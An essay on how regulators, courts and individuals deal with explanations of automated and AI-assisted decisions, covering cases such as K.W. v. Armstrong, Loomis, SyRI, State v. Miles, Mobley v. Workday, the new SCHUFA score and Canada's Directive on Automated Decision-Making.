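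The case would have been harder if an employee had clicked "confirm" before each deactivation. The authority would then have had to find out whether those employees really decided anything, by looking at how long they spent on each case, what they saw and how often they disagreed with the software. In March 2025 it consulted on draft guidance about this, according to PPC Land. Under the draft, reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when necessary.

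### Recruitment in 2027

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI, as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, according to its announcement *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. National authorities choose whether to take part. Those that do will look at tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and the related right of access. According to the Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, authorities do this work in their own countries and then combine the results.

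The action can go ahead before the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, because both rights come from the GDPR. It could also produce figures missing from the ICO's work on recruitment in the UK, such as how often managers depart from a tool's score. Many employers could start collecting such figures now, since recruitment software may already log whether anyone opened a candidate's CV before the rejection was sent.

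## What courts ask for

A court, unlike a regulator, decides only what the parties dispute. Someone who has lost a public benefit may argue that the agency never gave proper reasons. In almost any lawsuit about an AI system, one side will want to see how the other's system works. And if a party offers an AI system's output as proof of something, the judge has to decide whether it is reliable enough. The tests and burdens of proof differ:

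| Question | Usual test | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a public body give adequate reasons? | In the US, whether the person had a fair chance to find and correct mistakes; in European human rights cases, whether the interference with a right was lawful and proportionate | In the US, the person challenging the decision; in Europe, largely the state |
| Must a party disclose how its system works? | Relevance to the dispute, weighed against the cost and any trade secret | Whoever claims a secret must justify protecting it; the other side must then show why it needs the information |
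| Is an AI output reliable enough to be evidence? | Sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied | Whoever offers the evidence, on the balance of probabilities |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a forecast with an excellent record may be good evidence but give the person it concerns no reasons.

### When a public body has to give reasons

In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes a benefit someone already receives or a job they have a contract for, but not a benefit or job they only hope to get. When one of these is at stake, a court weighs what the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes, and whether better safeguards would be worth their cost. Giving reasons is one such safeguard, because people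 need them to find and correct mistakes.

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget for the care that lets them live outside institutions. When the state cut many of these budgets, it called its reasons trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The notices to participants mentioned only factors that might have affected a budget. Judge Lynn Winmill ruled this inadequate because the notice did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). A federal appeals court agreed in 2015, and the state had to make its formula public.

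Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, they could challenge it. The state had based it on past records but had thrown out about two thirds of them as incomplete or implausible. In *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), Judge Winmill held that the state was arbitrarily depriving people of their budgets, which violated due process.

The state agreed to design a new budget tool, which the parties thought might take two years. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. Another dispute concerned the manual for an assessment of people's needs, which was also secret and belongs to a professional association. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the court suggested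 the state could either provide independent assessors who had the manual and could testify for participants, or find an assessment that didn't withhold such information.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the SAS Institute that estimates how much a teacher has contributed to students' progress on tests. Courthouse News reports that soon after introducing the system in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its algorithms to the district or the teachers.

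In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith accepted that a teacher's score could be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that teachers had no way to find out. Even the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the limited data available. Correcting one score could also alter others, because the software calculated them all together.

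Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He did not think SAS should have to reveal its secrets, but he thought the district should stop basing such decisions on secret scores if it could not use them fairly. The case settled before trial, so there was no final ruling on due process. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that remained unverifiable. It also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

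The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that combined data from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups argued that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The burden of justification was mainly on the state, which may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law and is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

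The government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as fairly simple, but The Hague District Court (2020) could not check this. The government also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not ban such systems in general, but it held that the law behind SyRI did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough. Because of this secrecy, the state could not show that the interference with private life was justified. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, and SyRI ended.

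### Why Wisconsin allowed a secret score

Eric Loomis lost his case, although the scores about him were as secret as the ones in Houston. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending, and they rated him as high risk. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The software's maker would not reveal how COMPAS weighted the factors.

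The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that went into his COMPAS scores, but not how the software used them. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and later said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

The court then restricted how judges can use the tool. According to the passages quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, and they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals. Urban Milwaukee's *State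 High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* notes that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. The state could keep using COMPAS with these warnings, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Loomis's case differs from the others mainly in how the score was used. Idaho's formula set the budget, and in Houston a low score could be the reason someone lost their job, but Loomis's judge had, at least officially, based the sentence on other grounds. Loomis also knew about the score and could dispute its inputs, unlike most people whose data went through SyRI.

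This reasoning depends heavily on the judge's assurance that the score made no difference, which nobody can check. If it made none, there was little point in including it. The warnings also don't help a judge tell whether COMPAS is wrong about a particular defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court could not get proper answers about how the tool worked.

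### How one side gets to see the other's system

In an American civil case, each side can demand information that is relevant to the dispute and worth the cost of producing it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show that disclosure would harm it. The other side then has to show why it needs the secret, and the judge decides. The choice is rarely between full publication and nothing. (European courts also weigh trade secrets case by case, as in the Austrian dispute over a phone contract.)

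The usual compromise is a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. For source code, the company typically puts a copy on a computer without internet access in its lawyers' office. Named experts who don't work for a competitor can read it there and print a limited number of pages, then report to the lawyers who hired them. The court keeps confidential parts of the evidence out of the public file. The person who brought the case may never see the code and has to rely on an expert, which may be expensive. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, though American judges seldom do.

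Reading source code is a good way to find an explicit rule, such as one in a bank's software that replaces a missing credit limit with the applicant's highest past balance. It is less useful for a trained model, because the code may only describe how to train and run the model, while the model's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. An expert then needs the trained model, the data as they stood on the day of the decision, and permission to run the model on altered cases.

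### Facial recognition in two New Jersey cases

After an armed robbery in New Jersey in 2019, police ran grainy security footage through facial recognition software, which returned Francisco Arteaga's photograph as a match. He said he had never been to the state, and there was little other evidence against him. The state's appeals court (Mawla, 2023) ordered prosecutors to give him thirteen items, including the software's source code, its error rates, the photograph police had submitted and any edits to it, and the full list of candidate matches.

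Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that this did little to help him. He had already spent almost four years in jail and took a plea deal, so no jury heard what the thirteen items might have shown.

On 24 June 2026, in the case of Tybear Miles, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling. Prosecutors accuse Miles of a murder in Jersey City. An informant had recognised a man in video recorded near the scene and given police the man's Instagram name. Police ran the profile picture through facial recognition, which returned Miles and several others. Four people later looked at images from other cameras. His sister and a former girlfriend identified Miles, and a local man gave only a nickname. Nobody identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting.

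The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case. Writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) rejected this "rigid thirteen-item checklist". Miles is entitled to know which software police used, its version and known performance, and who ran the search. He must also get the picture police submitted, any edited copies and the resulting matches. The court expects this to be the minimum in most cases involving the technology.

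For proprietary material such as source code, the court applied a test from an earlier case about DNA software. The prosecution first has to show good cause for keeping the information secret. The defendant then has to show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it and whether a protective order would be enough. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had no detailed statement from an expert, and his lawyer told the court that the source code might not be very helpful. Miles can ask again once he knows more about the software.

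The search results already look more useful to Miles than the code. One search ranked him eighth out of ten, so seven other pictures ranked as more similar to the man on Instagram. Another search put pictures of Miles in the first five places. Prosecutors provided both lists, yet the state police had no record of any search about him. His lawyer can use all this to question the investigation and suggest that someone else was responsible, without understanding how the software measures a face.

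Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. The court disagreed because police had chosen to use it and Miles was entitled to challenge how they found him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that misidentifications by facial recognition have led to at least eight wrongful arrests in the US.

### Statistics in the Workday and UnitedHealth cases

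People who sue private companies often know even less at the start. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Mobley could not explain how the tools worked, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his main claims to proceed. She found it plausible that software was rejecting him, given the long run of rejections and the hour at which that email was sent. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. She later ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched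 on certain AI features. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

Plaintiffs need statistics to prove that a tool disadvantages older people. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 similarly qualified younger ones, and passes 100 of the older group and 200 of the younger. If age made no difference, we would expect it to pass about 150 from each. The gap of ten percentage points is about six standard errors, and American courts usually treat a gap of more than two or three as unlikely to be due to chance. The defendant must then show that the difference results from a reasonable factor other than age.

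A technical account of the model could not establish the gap in rejection rates, but the statistics alone are not enough. Employers choose which features to use and may add their own filters. Without the list of customers, the plaintiffs could not tell which rejections to count. They also need to know what the tool recommended in each case, because a manager's later decisions may have caused the difference.

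In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the families of patients allege that the insurer cut off payment for care after a hospital stay by relying on a program called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement. The program estimates how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue breach of contract and bad faith. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

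The families say that more than 90% of the refusals people appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and no one would know whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be treated as the program's error rate. For the contract claim, records of what staff did would be better evidence. If reviewers almost never departed from the program's estimate, or spent only a minute on each file, the families could argue that no doctor really made the decision.

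In both cases, outcomes and records of use have helped the plaintiffs more than an explanation of the model would have, partly because of what they have to prove. A plaintiff who alleged that a developer had deliberately built age into a model would find the model's features and code much more useful.

### When an AI output is itself evidence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert can testify in a US federal court only if the side that called the expert shows that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its known error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it.

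An expert who relies on AI has to meet this test, but evidence presented without an expert does not. An example is a face match presented by an employee who merely "pressed the button", in the words of the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to such evidence. The committee responsible for the evidence rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, published a first version of the proposal for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

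The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate.

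This is a sensible compromise for evidence, because a court can rely on a well-tested instrument without knowing everything that happens inside it. But the tests have to resemble the way the instrument was used in the case. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches two people once in 100,000 comparisons. A false match is very unlikely when the software checks one traveller against one passport, but police who compare one photograph with five million others should expect about 50. The draft's notes therefore tell judges to consider whether the system was validated in similar circumstances. They should also ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access.

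The rule would not have helped Miles, even in a federal court, because prosecutors did not plan to present the match at trial. It would also do little for most people refused a loan or a benefit, because the score in their cases is usually the thing in dispute, not evidence of some other fact.

The proposal may never become law. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department thought the rule would create problems where few exist, while other litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. In May the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn instead of publishing the revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration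 by the Advisory Committee* describes the October symposium as a chance to ask whether the rule was needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, which also includes a draft rule on deepfakes.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the ban to AI output, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had named the culprit. He thinks the many exceptions to the hearsay rules would let in the AI evidence that deserves to be admitted. The committee doubts that hearsay rules fit, because their remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a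 program. Under Bellin's approach, a judge would also still need some way to tell a reliable program from an unreliable one.

### An explanation chosen by one side

Suppose an applicant sues a bank, claiming that its model discriminates, and the bank's expert testifies that a feature attribution shows payment history was the main reason for the refusal. The expert can describe the method, show that the calculation is correct and repeat it in front of the judge. The testimony may well be admissible under Rule 702, even though another reasonable baseline for the attribution could have ranked credit use first, and the bank chose its baseline after the applicant sued.

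Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a company producing an explanation in a dispute can, without lying, pick the most favourable of several defensible accounts. The company has an interest in what the explanation shows, whereas a developer looking for a fault wants it to be right and can try several methods. The company also chooses the method, the settings and the comparison data, and for a complex model there is usually no agreed correct explanation to check the result against.

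Cross-examination is supposed to test this kind of choice. The applicant's lawyer can ask the expert how many baselines the bank tried and why it preferred this one. But unless the lawyer has their own expert with access to the model, the court learns that other explanations might exist but not what they are.

An explanation is much stronger if the bank chose the method before the dispute. A bank that has used the same baseline in every refusal letter for three years can hardly have picked it to defeat this claim. Reasons generated and stored on the day of the refusal are better evidence than reasons calculated for the trial, although they can still be wrong. If no such record exists, the two sides could agree on a method before either sees the result, or the judge could have a neutral expert choose one. The expert should report how the answer changes under other reasonable settings.

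The applicant's expert should also be able to test the explanation by running altered applications through the model. If the claim is about age, the expert can then look for other features that substitute for age.

Bordt and colleagues point out that someone with enough access to check an explanation could often examine the model directly. That is true for a claim about age, and a court would learn more from the altered applications than from an argument about baselines. An attribution can still suggest which features to test when a model has hundreds and the expert has only a few days to examine it.

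## What people do with the explanations they receive

Few people get an expert to test an explanation for them. Most read a letter or open an app on their own, then pay off a card, ask for a correction, complain or do nothing. The laws on explanations are based on the assumption that reading one helps, but it could help in some ways and not others. Someone may understand how a score works without noticing that one of the entries behind it is wrong. Someone who notices the error may fail to get it corrected, or may get it corrected and still not get the loan. An explanation can also make people trust a decision more without giving them any way to check it.

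Trust is the easiest of these outcomes to measure because a questionnaire is enough. Testing whether explanations help people catch mistakes is harder because researchers need decisions they already know are wrong.

### A score that people can add up

In March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit agency, introduced a score that is far easier to follow than its old ones. It runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, according to SCHUFA, and people now see the same number as the companies that ask about them. The points for three of the criteria work like this:

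| Criterion | Points | How someone gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | No default: 264. Default now settled: 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Under three months: 0. One year: 12. Four years: 23. Ten years: 49. Twenty years: 69. No bank contract: 18 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0 to 117 | None: 117. Three or more: 0 |

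While a default is still unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and just tells the company that the default exists.

SCHUFA says people can work out their own score without statistical expertise, which is believable, since they only have to add. They can also plan ahead. Someone who applies for a credit card in February, another in May and a third in August loses all 117 points in the last row. Three applications within 28 days count as one, so people who want to apply to several banks are better off doing so within that period.

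The table also lets outsiders question the method. Someone with no bank contract gets 18 points for that criterion. If they open their first account with an overdraft, they drop to zero, and a year later they have only 12. SCHUFA's reasons are that a bank doesn't yet know how a new customer will behave, and that a person without an account can't overdraw it. Both reasons are sensible, but together they mean people lose points when they start using a bank. Nobody could have spotted this in the old letters, which rated types of data from "++" to "--".

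### What people still complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations, covers complaints that people took to advice centres between March and May. Many of them could see the criteria but not why those criteria should count against them. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one person in Hesse, where moving house had become an issue. Others had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or provider. A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts could not accept a score of 695.

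Some people had asked SCHUFA about their own case and got a general description of the procedure. One person asked for a review and learned only that the score was correct and could not change. Another wanted to correct the date SCHUFA had recorded for a change of address. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate, which the person would have had to pay for, and did not say where it had got the date.

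The analysis can't show how common any of this is, because the advice centres wrote up cases that struck them as unusual, and vzbv warns against drawing conclusions about frequency. The accounts also give only the customer's side, but they still show which questions a table of points leaves unanswered.

One such question is why a score has changed. When SCHUFA switched systems, several people fell from "excellent" or "very good" to a lower grade, although their finances were the same. The table explains the new score but not the drop. To explain the drop, SCHUFA would have to compare the new calculation with the old one, which it never showed people in the same detail.

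Every point in the score of the man with €300,000 could be correct and the total could still understate how likely he is to pay, because SCHUFA doesn't collect data on savings. He needs a lender who will look at his bank statement, and a better explanation of the score won't get him one. A 22-year-old complained about being marked down for youth. Even with an overdraft since their 18th birthday, they would get 23 of the 69 points available for their oldest bank contract, and they can only wait for that number to rise.

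SCHUFA does not appear to have responded to the analysis itself, but it defends the criteria on its website. It argues that people who have kept to their bank contracts for a long time have shown that they handle money responsibly, and it says that people who apply for and take out many new accounts or cards default more often. The federation notes that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for switching providers. SCHUFA's arguments are proper justifications for a scoring method, but they are claims about borrowers in general, and a customer can't check them without SCHUFA's data.

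### Scores that people don't see

A person can fully understand SCHUFA's new score and still misunderstand why a bank refused them, because the bank may have used a different score or extra data. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Since summer 2025, SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get extra data from a pool of 40 criteria.

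SCHUFA denies breaking a promise. It says it never announced that there would be only one score. It also says the new score will replace six older industry-specific scores by the end of 2028. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the trade press, agrees that a bank has to judge a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 loan. But it criticizes SCHUFA for advertising complete transparency while selling banks data that customers don't see in the same way, such as the size of their loan and lease payments.

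The commentary seems right on both points. Someone who is refused a mortgage could spend a year improving a score the bank had barely looked at. Since November they have been able to ask for the main weights of any SCHUFA score that the new German law covers, but they first have to know the mortgage score exists.

### Trust and the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that they had received an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives average answers on seven-point scales:

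| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

A rise of 1.4 points in confidence is large for a few sentences of text, although it only takes people from distrust to just above the middle of the scale. We can't calculate a standardised effect size from the averages alone, because it also depends on how much the answers varied. If the averages are a fair guide, most people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing. The case was also imaginary, and someone who has really lost custody of a child or a large sum of money may behave differently.

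The researchers think explanations build trust by making the procedure feel fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is a good reason for courts to explain their decisions, because people who lose deserve respect too. But a court can write a respectful explanation that contains nothing anyone could use to find a mistake.

The researchers present the lower intention to appeal as a sign that explanations make rulings more legitimate in people's eyes. Whether it is good news depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings and 100 of them are wrong:

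| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Total appeals | Wrong rulings nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps people see mistakes | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a fifth. The first leaves ten more people with a wrong ruling, and the second leaves thirty fewer. Researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring only the overall wish to appeal. They would have to give some participants a ruling with a mistake in it and see whether the explanation made those people more likely to appeal and the others less likely.

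### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Some experiments have used this kind of design, but with people who receive advice from a model rather than people a model has refused. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, describes a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated its estimates and others saw only the results.

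People who saw the workings of a model with few features understood it better, in that they were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that people were more likely to accept an AI system's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were.

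I would expect a refused applicant to do better than these participants in one respect, 

because they know facts about themselves that the model may have wrong. Nobody estimating the price of a stranger's apartment has that advantage. The experiments are more worrying for the employee who reviews the complaint. That person is in much the same position as the participants, and a fluent explanation of the refusal may make them more likely to confirm it.

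### What people said they wanted in 2019

Before writing their guidance, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute consulted two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who deliberated after hearing from experts. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports the results. The jurors had to choose between systems that were more accurate and systems that gave better explanations. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

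ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that people's expectations also depended on how urgent the decision was, how much room there was for bias, and whether the person could change the factors behind it. The last of these fits the SCHUFA complaints, where people wanted to know how to improve. Participants generally expected an explanation from AI wherever they would expect one from a human.

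The juries involved a few dozen people. They met years before most of the public had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed since. The jurors also said what they wanted after days of discussion, which is weak evidence of what people do with a letter they read at home.

### How many people ask, and how many appeal

SCHUFA's new score attracted a lot of interest after its launch on 17 March. By 20 April, SCHUFA's account and its bonify app had gained more than 900,000 new users, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. That is about 1.3% of the 68 million people SCHUFA holds data on. The count excludes people who already had an account, and nobody knows how many of the new users read beyond the score itself.

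Far fewer people go on to dispute a result. The German parliament's cost estimate for the new scoring law implies a forecast of one challenge for every 400 requests for information. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, by the research organisation KFF (2025), gives actual figures for refusals by private Medicare insurers in the United States. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed.

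That makes 117 appeals and about 96 reversals for every 1,000 refusals. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not a computer played a part. These insurers already have to give specific reasons when they refuse treatment, so reasons alone evidently don't lead most people to appeal. Some of those who didn't appeal will have read the reasons and correctly concluded that they had no case. Others may have been too ill to appeal or doubted that it would work.

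An insurer or a bank could test how much its explanations matter by sending half of the people it refuses its usual letter and the other half a letter that also lists the data it used and where the data came from. Independent reviewers would then re-examine a random sample of refusals from both groups, including those nobody appealed. The letter that leaves fewer wrong refusals uncorrected is better, even if it leads to more complaints.

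## Whether unexplainable systems should be kept out of some decisions

A better refusal letter can help only if the organisation knows why it refused someone. Sometimes it doesn't, because the model is too complicated or the supplier won't say how it works. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the organisation should use that system.

Lawmakers can restrict the use of an unexplainable system in three ways. They can ban it. They can require reasons for each decision, which forces an organisation to give up any system that can't supply them. Or they can let the system advise but require a person to decide.

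Governments usually ban AI systems because of their purpose, and rarely because nobody can explain them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists uses of AI that the government was considering banning, including scoring people on their social behaviour, inferring emotions to judge someone's skills, and predicting from a profile who will commit a crime. Social scoring would be on the list even if anyone could calculate the score by hand.

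A duty to give reasons can in effect ban unexplainable systems, depending on what counts as a reason. The US consumer finance regulator once concluded that lenders may not use a model if it is too complex for them to give specific reasons for a refusal. But if "credit use" is specific enough, a lender can use Shapley values to produce such reasons for almost any model.

If the law requires only that a person make the decision, an opaque system can still recommend what to decide. The applicant then gets a real explanation only if that person has reasons beyond the system's recommendation.

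### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires both reasons and a human decision only when the stakes are high enough. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that only advise an official, such as software that screens CVs, recommends refusing a benefit or estimates the probability of fraud. It doesn't cover software that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age, and the tax agency is exempt under its own statute.

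Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns it to one of four levels. The government last revised the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and *SCITUS* (2026) reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The draft for that revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), set these requirements:

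| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Little, easily reversed | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| **Explanation** | Published account of how the system works | Also the reasons for any refusal, sent to the person | As Level II | As Level II |
| **Final decision** | System or human | System or human | Human | Human |
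| **Approval to operate** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Canadian government renumbered some clauses in the revision of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* before adopting it, and may have reworded others. The rule on human decisions predates the revision, since it also appears in the previous version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) treats the rule as current.

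At Level II and above, the draft entitles anyone refused a benefit or service to know the main factors behind the system's output, such as the scoring or the weights, and how officials used that output. A department can't provide that information for a system it doesn't understand. But approvals need no individual explanation, so a department could use an opaque model to approve the easy claims and leave every refusal to an official. The department would still have to publish a general account of the model, including the criteria the model uses.

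The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines how strict the rules for a system are, but it gives opacity little weight. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, account for at most 15 of the 169 risk points. Under the tool's instructions, officials who don't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option, so an official who doesn't know whether a system can explain its outputs records the lowest possible risk for that question.

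A department can also take 15% off its score by having enough safeguards, such as audit trails and consultations. Suppose a system gets 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts the system at Level II. The system may then refuse people by itself. Safeguards deserve some credit, but it seems wrong that they can remove the requirement for a human decision.

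The directive doesn't apply to private companies. *SCITUS* describes Bill C-36, tabled in June 2026, which would require companies to explain automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue.

### Refusals of medical treatment in the United States

American patients often need their health insurer's approval before they get a treatment. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counted six states that had, by August 2025, restricted how insurers use AI to refuse it. Their laws generally forbid insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care unless a health professional with relevant expertise reviews and approves the decision.

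State laws differ in how they limit AI's role in refusing care on grounds of medical necessity. In California, since January 2025, such a refusal can't rest solely on an algorithm's determination, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Washington's law took effect on 11 June 2026 and leaves these refusals to licensed professionals, who must evaluate the patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires an independent medical judgement that AI doesn't dictate, and makes insurers disclose whether they use AI in these reviews (Holland & Knight, 2026).

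Texas goes furthest, with a law that forbids an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as quoted by the American Medical Association. Insurers can still use such systems for administration and fraud detection. Read literally, the ban could prevent a doctor from relying on a program's recommendation at all when refusing care. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes it more narrowly, as a ban on automated refusals without human oversight. The group also fears that a federal executive order will weaken enforcement of state laws like this one.

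These laws restrict what the algorithm may do, but they don't generally require anyone to be able to explain it. Another 2026 law, House File 2635, requires reviewers to give written reasons for a refusal and the criteria they used, but it imposes no disclosure duties specific to AI, according to the National Law Review. A doctor can comply by giving clinical reasons, even if nobody understands the program that recommended the refusal. That protects the patient if the doctor made the decision independently. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that nobody at their insurer made an independent decision.

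The federal government has a similar rule for private Medicare plans. Since January 2024, these plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances and have a suitable health professional review those decisions, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

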